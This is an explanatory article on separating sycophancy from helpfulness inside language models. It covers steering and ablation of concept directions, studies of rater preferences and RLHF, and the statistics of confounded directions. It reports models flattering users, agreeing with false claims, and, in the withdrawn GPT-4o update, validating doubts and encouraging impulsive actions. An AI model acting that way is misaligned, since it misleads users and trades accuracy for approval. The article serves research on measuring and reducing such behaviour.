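# Telling apart entangled traits inside language models, such as sycophancy and helpfulness

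## What it means for two traits to be entangled

Sycophancy in a language model is agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts or the quality of their work warrant. Developers try to reduce it without losing the helpfulness that often comes with it, since the same polite, agreeable reply can help one user and mislead another. To do this, researchers have looked for each trait in the numbers a model computes as it produces a reply. Traits that look alike in a model's replies may also be hard to tell apart in these numbers, in which case they are entangled. For example, a measurement attributed to sycophancy may partly reflect ordinary agreement, warmth or politeness. The term "entangled" covers several situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

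### Reading and changing a model's internals

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of numbers often thousands of entries long. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the main channel, the residual stream, as a running sum in which each layer reads the vector built up by earlier layers and adds its own output. Below, h stands for one such activation.

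A concept direction is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a trait. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the text is supposed to express the trait. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found concepts that no straight line can represent. Even when a direction works, the model may also represent the trait elsewhere, in a form nobody has looked for.

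The simplest recipe for a concept direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects examples that show the trait and examples that lack it, averages the activations of each group, and subtracts:

w = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without it)

Anything else that differs on average between the two groups ends up in w too.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, that researchers train to read a trait from activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may never read it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the trait. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that succeeds by detecting how common each word is.

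To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. Ablation removes a component or direction instead. To ablate a direction, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes a common version of directional ablation, which scales a difference in means to length one and removes it at every token position in every layer. If the model's behaviour then changes, something along that direction probably contributed to it. If the behaviour doesn't change, we can conclude much less, because the model may hold a second copy of the same information.

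### Two words that are hard to pin down

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects earlier definitions of sycophancy. The most popular one describes answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, which covers agreement but leaves out flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model can disagree and still praise too much, or agree without praising at all. Their measure estimates how much praise a situation warrants, based on the quality of the contribution and the person's expected ability, and counts only the praise beyond that amount. For example, congratulating a child for solving 5 + 5 may be fine, but congratulating a mathematics professor in the same words is flattery.

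*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) applies the same logic to agreement. Confirming a correct claim is helpful, and agreement counts against the model only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. On either measure, one cannot tell whether a reply is sycophantic from its wording without also knowing what the user said and whether the user was right, or how good the work was.

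Helpfulness has no comparable standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking each rater's consistency does not reveal the problem, since a rater can consistently apply the wrong meaning. Developers still rely on these ratings, which may already reward agreement, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreement in three datasets of human preferences. No known study has isolated a single direction for helpfulness. Researchers instead use proxies such as correct agreement, warmth or rated quality, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

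Where, then, does help end and sycophancy begin? Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, answer that sycophancy is a boundary failure. A model has to get along with people, which they call social alignment, and it has to stay truthful and correct people where necessary, which they call epistemic integrity. Sycophancy occurs when the first comes at the expense of the second. Their decision rule has three conditions, all of them necessary:

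- The user gives a cue, by expressing or implying a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of themselves.
- The reply shifts toward that cue. A friendly tone alone does not count.
- The shift damages epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving out a correction, accepting a doubtful premise or overstating certainty.

In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply names some strengths and suggests checking how well the introduction motivates the problem before submission. Another says that the advisor is probably too cautious and that more revision is hardly worth the time. Both replies are kind to the user's opinion, but only the second meets the third condition, because it replaces doubt with confidence that is unearned even if the introduction happens to be good.

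A definition that can catch such cases takes more judgement to apply. In a pilot, three annotators applied the rule to 48 items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift, 0.72 for the damage and 0.67 for the final verdict. So people can use the rule with written guidance, but its labels are still noisy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the rival view that sycophancy should be tied to factual accuracy. That definition would give more reproducible labels but would miss the conference example.

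Researchers disagree more than those three annotators. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions: whether the reply concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and whether the behaviour is explicit or works through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers covered models explicitly giving in to users on checkable claims, while only one covered implicit deference to a user's abilities or character.

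They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed little on which behaviours qualify. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean that the experts were interchangeable. The average over all 106 had a reliability of 0.96, but averaging over that many raters gives a high figure even when individual raters agree little.

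The disagreement has a pattern. Experts gave similar average scores to explicit and implicit deference toward a user's position (1.13 and 1.20). For behaviour toward the user as a person, they gave explicit forms, such as unwarranted praise, an average of 1.15, but implicit forms only 0.14, which is close to neutral. These implicit forms include softened criticism and a deferential tone, the behaviours most easily mistaken for ordinary consideration.

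Benchmarks that measure different kinds of sycophancy can rank the same model in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues report that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which scores social validation in open-ended advice. A "sycophancy direction" is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on which behaviours the examples used to find it show.

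### The agreement grid

Simple arithmetic avoids most of these disputes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses cases in which a user gives an answer to a problem such as 18 − 12 and asks for the model's view. The user may say 5 or 6, and the model may agree or disagree.

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User says 6 (true) | Genuine agreement: the model answers 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the model answers 5, say |
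| User says 5 (false) | Sycophantic agreement: the model answers 5 | Correct disagreement: the model answers 6 |

(A model that answers 7 to a user who said 5 has also disagreed incorrectly.)

The grid is informative only if the model can do the arithmetic. If a model already computes 18 − 12 as 5, its agreement with a user who says 5 reflects ignorance rather than sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore keep only the items the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The correct answer must be at least about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies.

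In both cells of the left-hand column, the model repeats the user's number, so the cells differ only in whether the user's claim is true. Praise varies independently of all four cells, since a model can call the user brilliant before giving any of these answers.

Genuine agreement is a narrow stand-in for helpfulness here, because correct disagreement helps the user too, arguably more. The grid also covers only explicit agreement on checkable claims, the part of the subject that researchers already study most.

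### Three kinds of entanglement

A researcher who asks whether sycophantic and genuine agreement are entangled could be asking about the data, the model's internal representation, or the effects of an intervention.

Two traits are entangled in the data when they occur together. Suppose a collection contains replies by two writers, one who agrees with every claim (the left-hand column of the grid) and one who disputes every claim (the right-hand column). The writer who agrees with true claims also agrees with false ones, so we can't tell from the replies which of these two habits a measurement reflects.

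In the representation, two traits are entangled when the concept direction for one has a component along the concept direction for the other. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.5, moving an activation by α along the first also moves it by α/2 along the second.

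Two traits are entangled under intervention if changing one also changes the other. For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is 6. Someone steers the model to stop answering 5 to users who say 5, and it also stops answering 6 to some of the users who say 6.

Any of these can occur without the other two. The two writers' replies are entangled only in the data. The correlation comes from who wrote the replies, and a model that processes them could still represent the two kinds of agreement at right angles and respond separately to steering along each. Adding a third writer who agrees only with true claims would break the correlation without changing anything inside the model.

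Filling all four cells equally removes the correlation, but the two directions may still share a component. If later layers don't use that component, changing it doesn't change the model's answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues found something close to this when they varied the truth of the user's claim independently. In early layers of the model they studied most closely, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. Steering began to have effects only around layer 20, by which point the directions had diverged.

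Finally, spillover can occur without correlated data or aligned directions. Two directions at right angles can feed the same later computation, such as one that makes the model more likely to begin with "yes", and then pushing on either changes both kinds of agreement. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any examples labelled for sycophancy. These role vectors were nearly at right angles to a purpose-built sycophancy vector (absolute cosines below 0.17), but on average they achieved 68% of its reduction in sycophancy on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, because random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in that model.

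### What a blunt intervention can cost

An intervention against "sycophancy" that actually acts on agreement makes the model disagree more often, whether the user is right or wrong. The user who wrongly said 5 gets corrected, as intended, but the user who correctly said 6 may now be told that 6 is wrong. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues more generally that treating every kind of agreement alike risks over-correcting useful social behaviour.

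Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a steering vector for reducing sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by presenting both sides of each topic, for instance a user who thinks the Earth is flat and a user who thinks it is round. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for disagreement and agreement. It cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both sides, but it also cut agreement with plainly true statements by 14% or 20%, depending on which of the paper's breakdowns one uses. The two kinds of agreement occupied largely distinct regions of the model's activation space, but the vector overlapped with both about equally.

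A test that used only false statements would have missed the damage. The unsteered model already agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time, so steering could reduce that agreement very little. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to talk like a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual prompt.

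Spillover of this size is not inevitable. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims while steering it with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector or the purpose-built sycophancy vector. With each vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times. But the test was small and was graded afterwards by an AI reviewer, so it could easily have missed a loss as large as the one Buchan found.

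## Why sycophancy and helpfulness occur together

Traits can occur together for different reasons, and the reason determines how to separate them. For sycophancy and helpfulness, most of the evidence fits one of three causal graphs. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X would change Y.

- Shared cause: sycophancy ← training reward → helpfulness. One reward strengthens both traits. Neither depends on the other, so a different reward, or an intervention on the finished model, could in principle change one alone. Comparing models at different stages of training won't separate them, because both rise together.
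- Means to an end: warmth → agreement. A model that keeps a friendly tone may avoid contradicting people because contradiction sounds unfriendly. Separation then works in one direction only. Someone can reduce agreement and keep the warmth, but making the model warmer also makes it more agreeable unless something blocks the link.
- Shared measurement: agreement → rating ← help. Raters give higher scores to replies that help and also to replies that agree. The traits themselves may be unrelated, but a concept direction built from highly rated replies will carry some agreement however carefully a researcher computes it. The remedy is a better label.

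More than one causal graph can apply at once. Ratings that mix helpfulness with agreement are a shared measurement of both, and when developers train a model on those ratings, the ratings also become a shared cause of both.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared 15,000 of these pairs on 24 features (23 by the main text's count), such as which reply was more truthful, friendlier, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

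P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Because the formula includes all the features together, the weight on agreement estimates its effect when the two replies are otherwise alike.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature had a large effect, and the strongest raised a reply's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest features, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

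Weights in such a regression become unreliable when features are strongly correlated, so Sharma and colleagues checked for this. GPT-4 had judged agreement with a user's stated beliefs separately from agreement with their implied beliefs. The estimated weights of these two features had a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest of any pair, which meant that their sum could be estimated more reliably than either weight alone. The paper therefore reports only their combined effect. Sharma and colleagues also refitted the regression with a sixth of the data left out and with individual features removed. Agreement ranked near the top of the features each time, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

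These checks leave open whether the crowdworkers rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. The formula has separate terms for agreement and truthfulness but no term for their combination, so the weight on agreement averages over users who were right and users who were wrong. The weight would still be positive if the crowdworkers mostly rewarded agreement with users who were right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. Their measure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Besides HH-RLHF, they used Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

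| Preference for the more agreeable reply (percentage points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the regression, raters favoured agreement much more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Some of the weight that Sharma and colleagues found therefore probably reflects raters rewarding genuine agreement. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, raters favoured agreement most where the user was wrong. (The last two rows differ in subject as well as validity, so comparing them within a column doesn't isolate the effect of validity.) Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset rewards agreement for good reasons, a model may learn from it to agree with users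 in general.

Except perhaps for some of the Chatbot Arena voters, these raters had no personal stake in the user's claim. People who do have a stake rate agreement more generously. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

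Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back for similar questions. They also had more trust in the source's competence and integrity. At least in the imagined conflicts, the higher ratings can't be explained by the affirming replies being right, since the scenarios were chosen because most people disagreed with the view those replies affirmed.

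One of the experiments also varied tone, so that some of the disapproving replies were warm and human-like and some of the affirming ones were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on rated quality. Affirmation itself therefore raised the ratings, and a developer who only made the model sound less friendly would probably not remove the incentive. However, participants saw either validation or disapproval, with no neutral condition, and a gentle correction might have scored better than the disapproving reply.

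The written rubrics that AI judges use can contain the same confusion. Li and colleagues note that evaluators often ask a judge to rate "helpfulness" or overall quality without specifying how to treat rapport or validation. To test rubrics that do specify this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

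They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, using one rubric that favoured each value and one that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10, and by the end it was positive for all 20 values. This shows the mechanism works, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

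### How one reward raises several traits

A model trained on such ratings will tend to give more of whatever goes along with a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of this: sycophancy rises with further optimisation when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies of the starting model. A standard formula makes the reason visible. In a common idealisation of this training, the probability of a reply y becomes proportional to

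p₀(y) · exp(β r(y))

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for the reply, r is the reward and β measures how hard the training optimises. For any trait t that a reply can have more or less of, it follows that

rate at which average t changes with β = Cov(t, r)

The covariance is computed over the replies the model currently gives. It is positive when replies with more of the trait tend to earn more reward, even if the reward is not given for that trait. Suppose raters cared only about thoroughness. If the model's thorough replies also happened to contain more flattery, training would increase both.

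Because the covariance depends on which replies the model produces, the formula also suggests that training would not increase flattery in a model that gave thorough replies with and without flattery equally often. If raters liked flattery for its own sake, though, changing the mix of replies would not be enough.

The evidence from real training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning: giving more positive feedback on work the user liked, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. And when they used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes and deferred to their wrong answers less often.

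In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The model's apparent preference for agreement may partly be a preference for explanation, which a bare correction lacks. The comparison was a deliberately tough test for the corrections, since each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts.

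The best-known case outside the laboratory is the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

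The tests before release had much the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI's evaluations of usefulness and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive results. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy.

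Training can also increase sycophancy together with traits that are clearly unhelpful. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports experiments on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers found concept directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), then trained the models on datasets designed to bring out unwanted traits. After training on one dataset, which contained wrong answers to maths problems, a model gave replies that showed all three traits. It is hard to see how flattery could be a means to making things up, or the reverse, so a shared cause in the training is the more natural explanation. Sycophancy may therefore rise for reasons unrelated to pleasing raters.

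### Warmth as a route to agreement

OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also suggested that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. People soften unwelcome truths to stay on good terms, and a model that learns warmth from human text might learn to do the same.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly while keeping their meaning and facts, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

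On questions without any added context, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"). Because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief, subtracting the 7.4-point gap suggests that only about four of the 11 points come from giving in to the user. Warmth training seems to have caused ordinary inaccuracy as well as sycophantic agreement.

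Several controls make it less likely that the training simply damaged the models:

- Scores on general knowledge and mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point gap only to 7.0.
- Three of the models also received training on cold rewrites of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

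The cold training is the most informative of these because it changed style by the same procedure without causing comparable harm. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that the cold and warm rewrites may differ in ways other than warmth.

That concession bears on which causal graph applies. The researchers assigned training data to models, and they did not assign warmth alone. Their idea of warm language includes validating language, which is already close to agreement. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the facts, and the researchers compared 50 of its rewrites with the originals, but if the rewrites still taught the models to validate users a little more, the graph would be

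warmth ← training data → agreement

and not training data → warmth → agreement. Both graphs predict warmer models that agree more. They differ in what would happen if someone removed the warmth from a trained model's replies: agreement should fall under the chain, but not necessarily under the shared cause.

Experiments that leave the model's weights unchanged avoid part of this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three models to be warm, without training them for warmth, and saw similar but smaller and less consistent effects. So at least some of the link between warmth and agreement existed before the warmth training.

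Personalisation, another feature meant to help, has a comparable effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question and compared the replies of 14 models with and without it. Inappropriate agreement increased in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text was not the cause. The range across models also suggests that a model can be told about a user without becoming much more sycophantic.

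If agreement does follow from warmth, weakening the link between them is a promising approach. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly. They leave open whether either method would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

### Breaking the link during training

Other researchers have tried to change the data or the reward so that agreement and helpfulness no longer occur together. For preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking separately how strongly raters favour agreement with valid claims and with invalid ones, then reweighting the comparisons before training. They did not test this by training a model on reweighted data.

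*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into five terms: resisting pressure, following the evidence, keeping a consistent position, suppressing agreement and being factually correct. It does this because a single score can't distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer under social pressure from one that ignores the evidence in front of it. The training data pair a pressure-free version of each question with versions in which the user claims different levels of authority, and the accompanying evidence comes in two orientations.

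Separate reward terms let a developer see which behaviour earned the reward, but they don't guarantee separate traits. A term that suppresses agreement could also discourage genuine agreement, and the terms for evidence and correctness would then have to offset this. The paper describes its work as a controlled case study of pressure from authority and doesn't claim to remove sycophancy in general.

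General methods for removing irrelevant features from reward models may miss sycophancy. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a term to reward-model training based on how well a second network can reconstruct the prompt from a reply. This makes sense for a feature such as length, which has little to do with what the user asked. But a user's mistaken belief is part of the prompt, and a reply that repeats it matches the prompt very well, so there is no obvious reason the score would penalize that reply.

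Removing visibly sycophantic examples also has limits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies models trained on pairs of better and worse replies generated by a teacher model. The data were neutral with respect to sycophancy, yet sycophantic agreement could still pass to the trained model, depending on the teacher. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had first answered correctly, then challenged those answers in 11 ways, such as by demanding that the model acknowledge a supposed mistake.

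Anthropic reports that training on real conversations that strongly activated the sycophancy direction made models more sycophantic, even after an AI filter had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the examples that strongly activated the direction were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which a person checking for flattery might well have let through.

Anthropic's researchers also tried to block the effect of bad data without removing the data. While training a model on it, they added the direction for the unwanted trait to the model's activations. Because this already supplied the trait, training built less of it into the weights. The researchers stopped adding the direction after training. This method limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test, whereas steering against the traits after training could lower the score.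 But MMLU doesn't measure warmth or genuine agreement, so a model could lose some of either without its score falling.

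## How correlated traits distort directions and attributions

Suppose a researcher wants a concept direction for flattery, and most of the flattering replies in the data are also warm. If the researcher ignores warmth, the flattery direction is biased because it includes some warmth. If the researcher labels both traits and estimates them together, there may be too few replies with only one trait, which makes both estimates noisy. People often confuse the bias with the noise because the same correlation causes both. But collecting more of the same data reduces only the noise, and the standard diagnostics for noise can look fine when the bias is large.

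### Bias from a trait left out

Let a be 1 for a flattering reply and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 for a warm reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose each trait adds its own vector to the activation:

h = a·v_A + b·v_B + noise

Here v_A and v_B are the model's true directions for flattery and warmth. The noise stands for everything else, and we assume it has the same average in flattering and unflattering replies.

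Among the flattering replies, a is always 1, and b is 1 for a fraction P(b=1 | a=1) of them. Their average activation is therefore v_A + P(b=1 | a=1)·v_B, plus the average noise. Among the unflattering replies, the average is P(b=1 | a=0)·v_B, plus the same noise. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference in means:

w_A = v_A + [P(b=1 | a=1) − P(b=1 | a=0)]·v_B

The bracket measures how much more common warmth is among the flattering replies. Unless it is zero, the direction for flattery contains some warmth.

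Take 100 replies, of which 50 flatter the user and 50 are warm. Of the 50 flattering replies, 40 are warm, and of the 50 unflattering ones, 10 are. The bracket is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose also that the true directions have length one and are at right angles, so that we can write them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The estimated direction for flattery is (1, 0.6), and the same calculation for warmth gives (0.6, 1). The cosine between these estimates is

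(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88

which is an angle of 28 degrees instead of 90. Someone who saw only this cosine would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes flattery from warmth, although here the two traits are entangled only in the data.

Interventions that use the distorted direction have the same error. Steering along (1, 0.6) adds 0.6 units of warmth for every unit of flattery. Ablating that direction moves a reply that was flattering but not warm from (1, 0) to about (0.26, −0.44), so the reply keeps about a quarter of its flattery and becomes colder than neutral. A reply that was warm but not flattering moves from (0, 1) to about (−0.44, 0.74), losing about a quarter of its warmth and becoming less flattering than neutral.

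Making warmth equally common in both groups helps correct the vector, but this requires enough examples of each trait without the other. A larger sample with the same proportions would only estimate the wrong vector more precisely. Making the two biased directions orthogonal afterwards does not generally recover the true ones.

With more traits, the formula gains one term for each trait that differs on average between the groups. A term can be negative. For example, if flattering replies contain less criticism than the others, the flattery direction points partly away from criticism. This happens even if nobody has labeled or thought of these traits.

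The derivation also assumes that the contributions add. If the model has an extra response to the combination of two traits, a difference in means includes part of that response even when the data are balanced. This could matter for sycophantic agreement, which is a combination of the model agreeing and the user being wrong.

### Noise when both traits go in

When both labels are available, a researcher can regress the activations on a and b together. If the additive model holds, this recovers v_A and v_B on average. In effect, it compares flattering replies with unflattering ones that are equally warm. In the example above, only 20 of the 100 replies have one trait without the other, which limits the comparison's precision.

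The variance inflation factor, or VIF, measures the loss of precision:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one trait that the other traits in the regression can predict. In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance inflation factor (VIF) by writing the variance of a fitted weight as a product of two terms. The first reflects how much the outcome varies once the features are known, divided by the sample size. The second is the VIF, which depends only on how the features relate to each other. They also show that this product is a lower bound on the total variance, because the weights can vary between datasets for other reasons that textbook assumptions rule out.

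With two traits, R² is their correlation squared. A correlation of 0.6 gives a VIF of 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56, and a correlation of 0.95 gives 10.3. Standard errors grow with the square root of the VIF, so they are 1.25 and 3.2 times larger than for uncorrelated traits. At 0.95, a researcher would need about ten times as many examples to make up for the correlation, because few replies have one trait without the other. In balanced data, where the correlation equals the bracket in the formula for w_A, only 25 of 1,000 replies do.

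A high VIF shows that a weight is unstable, but in a regression with many traits it doesn't show which traits are hard to separate. Two diagnostics associated with the statistician David Belsley identify those traits. Both start from uncorrelated combinations of the traits. For two positively correlated traits, these are the sum (both traits rise together) and the difference (one rises while the other falls). If the traits are standardised and the sum and difference are each divided by √2, the sum has variance 1 + r and the difference has variance 1 − r, where r is the correlation.

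- The condition index of a combination is the square root of the largest of these variances divided by its own. For the difference at r = 0.95, it is √(1.95 / 0.05) ≈ 6.2.
- The variance-decomposition proportions are the shares of a weight's variance that come from each combination. At r = 0.95, the VIF of 10.26 is made up of 0.26 from the sum and 10 from the difference, so the difference accounts for 97.5% of the variance of both weights.

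When a combination of traits has a high condition index and accounts for more than half the variance of each of two or more weights, the effects of the traits with those weights can't be separated using the data. A common threshold for a high index is 30, but it doesn't carry over directly to the values here because Belsley scaled the variables differently, without centring them.

The condition index in this example, 6.2, is also the ratio of the standard error of the difference between the two weights to the standard error of their sum. The data therefore clearly show the combined effect of flattery and warmth, but give little information about how much each contributes.

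### Two warnings from outside language models

In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The researchers tried to use distances in the maze to predict which it would do.

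Six distances were each useful on their own for predicting whether the network would go to the cheese. All six had negative weights, meaning that the network was less likely to go there when the distance was greater. Two of them were nearly the same quantity, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5 × 5 region around that corner. Their variance inflation factors were 107.96 and 107.52. When all six distances went into one regression, three of the weights turned positive.

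Mini and colleagues therefore looked for weights that kept their sign across 2,000 random splits of the data and across random subsets of the predictors. They report that three predictors had such weights, and they built their main analysis on those three. But one of them, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes part, has a weight of +0.523 in their regression with six predictors and −0.516 in the one with three. One of these figures may be a misprint. If both are right, the sign depends on which other predictors are included. Prediction accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since it was 84.1% with six predictors and 82.4% with three.

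These regressions predicted the network's choices from features of the maze, not from activations. But a regression of a model's replies on several trait scores has the same structure and could go wrong in the same way.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues found that even a large sample may not produce sensible weights. They predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features of their chemical composition. With 810 examples, many of the weights varied between resampled datasets by at least their average size. With 20 times as many examples, the weights became stable and the model predicted new materials about as well as the ones it had been fitted to. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses, two almost identical features, still had weights of opposite sign, even though each on its own was correlated with the temperature in the same direction.

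These weights aren't necessarily errors. A weight in a multiple regression describes how the predicted outcome changes when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed. If two features almost always change together, that situation rarely occurs, so even a precise weight may be of little use. If a probe for flattery and a probe for warmth gave nearly the same score to every reply, opposite weights on them would not show that one trait encourages agreement and the other discourages it.

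### Why a low factor doesn't clear a direction

Sharma, Liu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that treats a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 10 as severe collinearity. Mini and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 4. A low VIF for flattery and warmth doesn't guarantee that their concept directions are free of contamination if those directions are computed as differences in means.

The table applies the formulas above to two traits that each occur in half the replies and have true directions at right angles.

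| Correlation between the traits | VIF | Increase in standard error (both traits included) | Cosine between differences in means (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 5% | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 25% | 0.88 |
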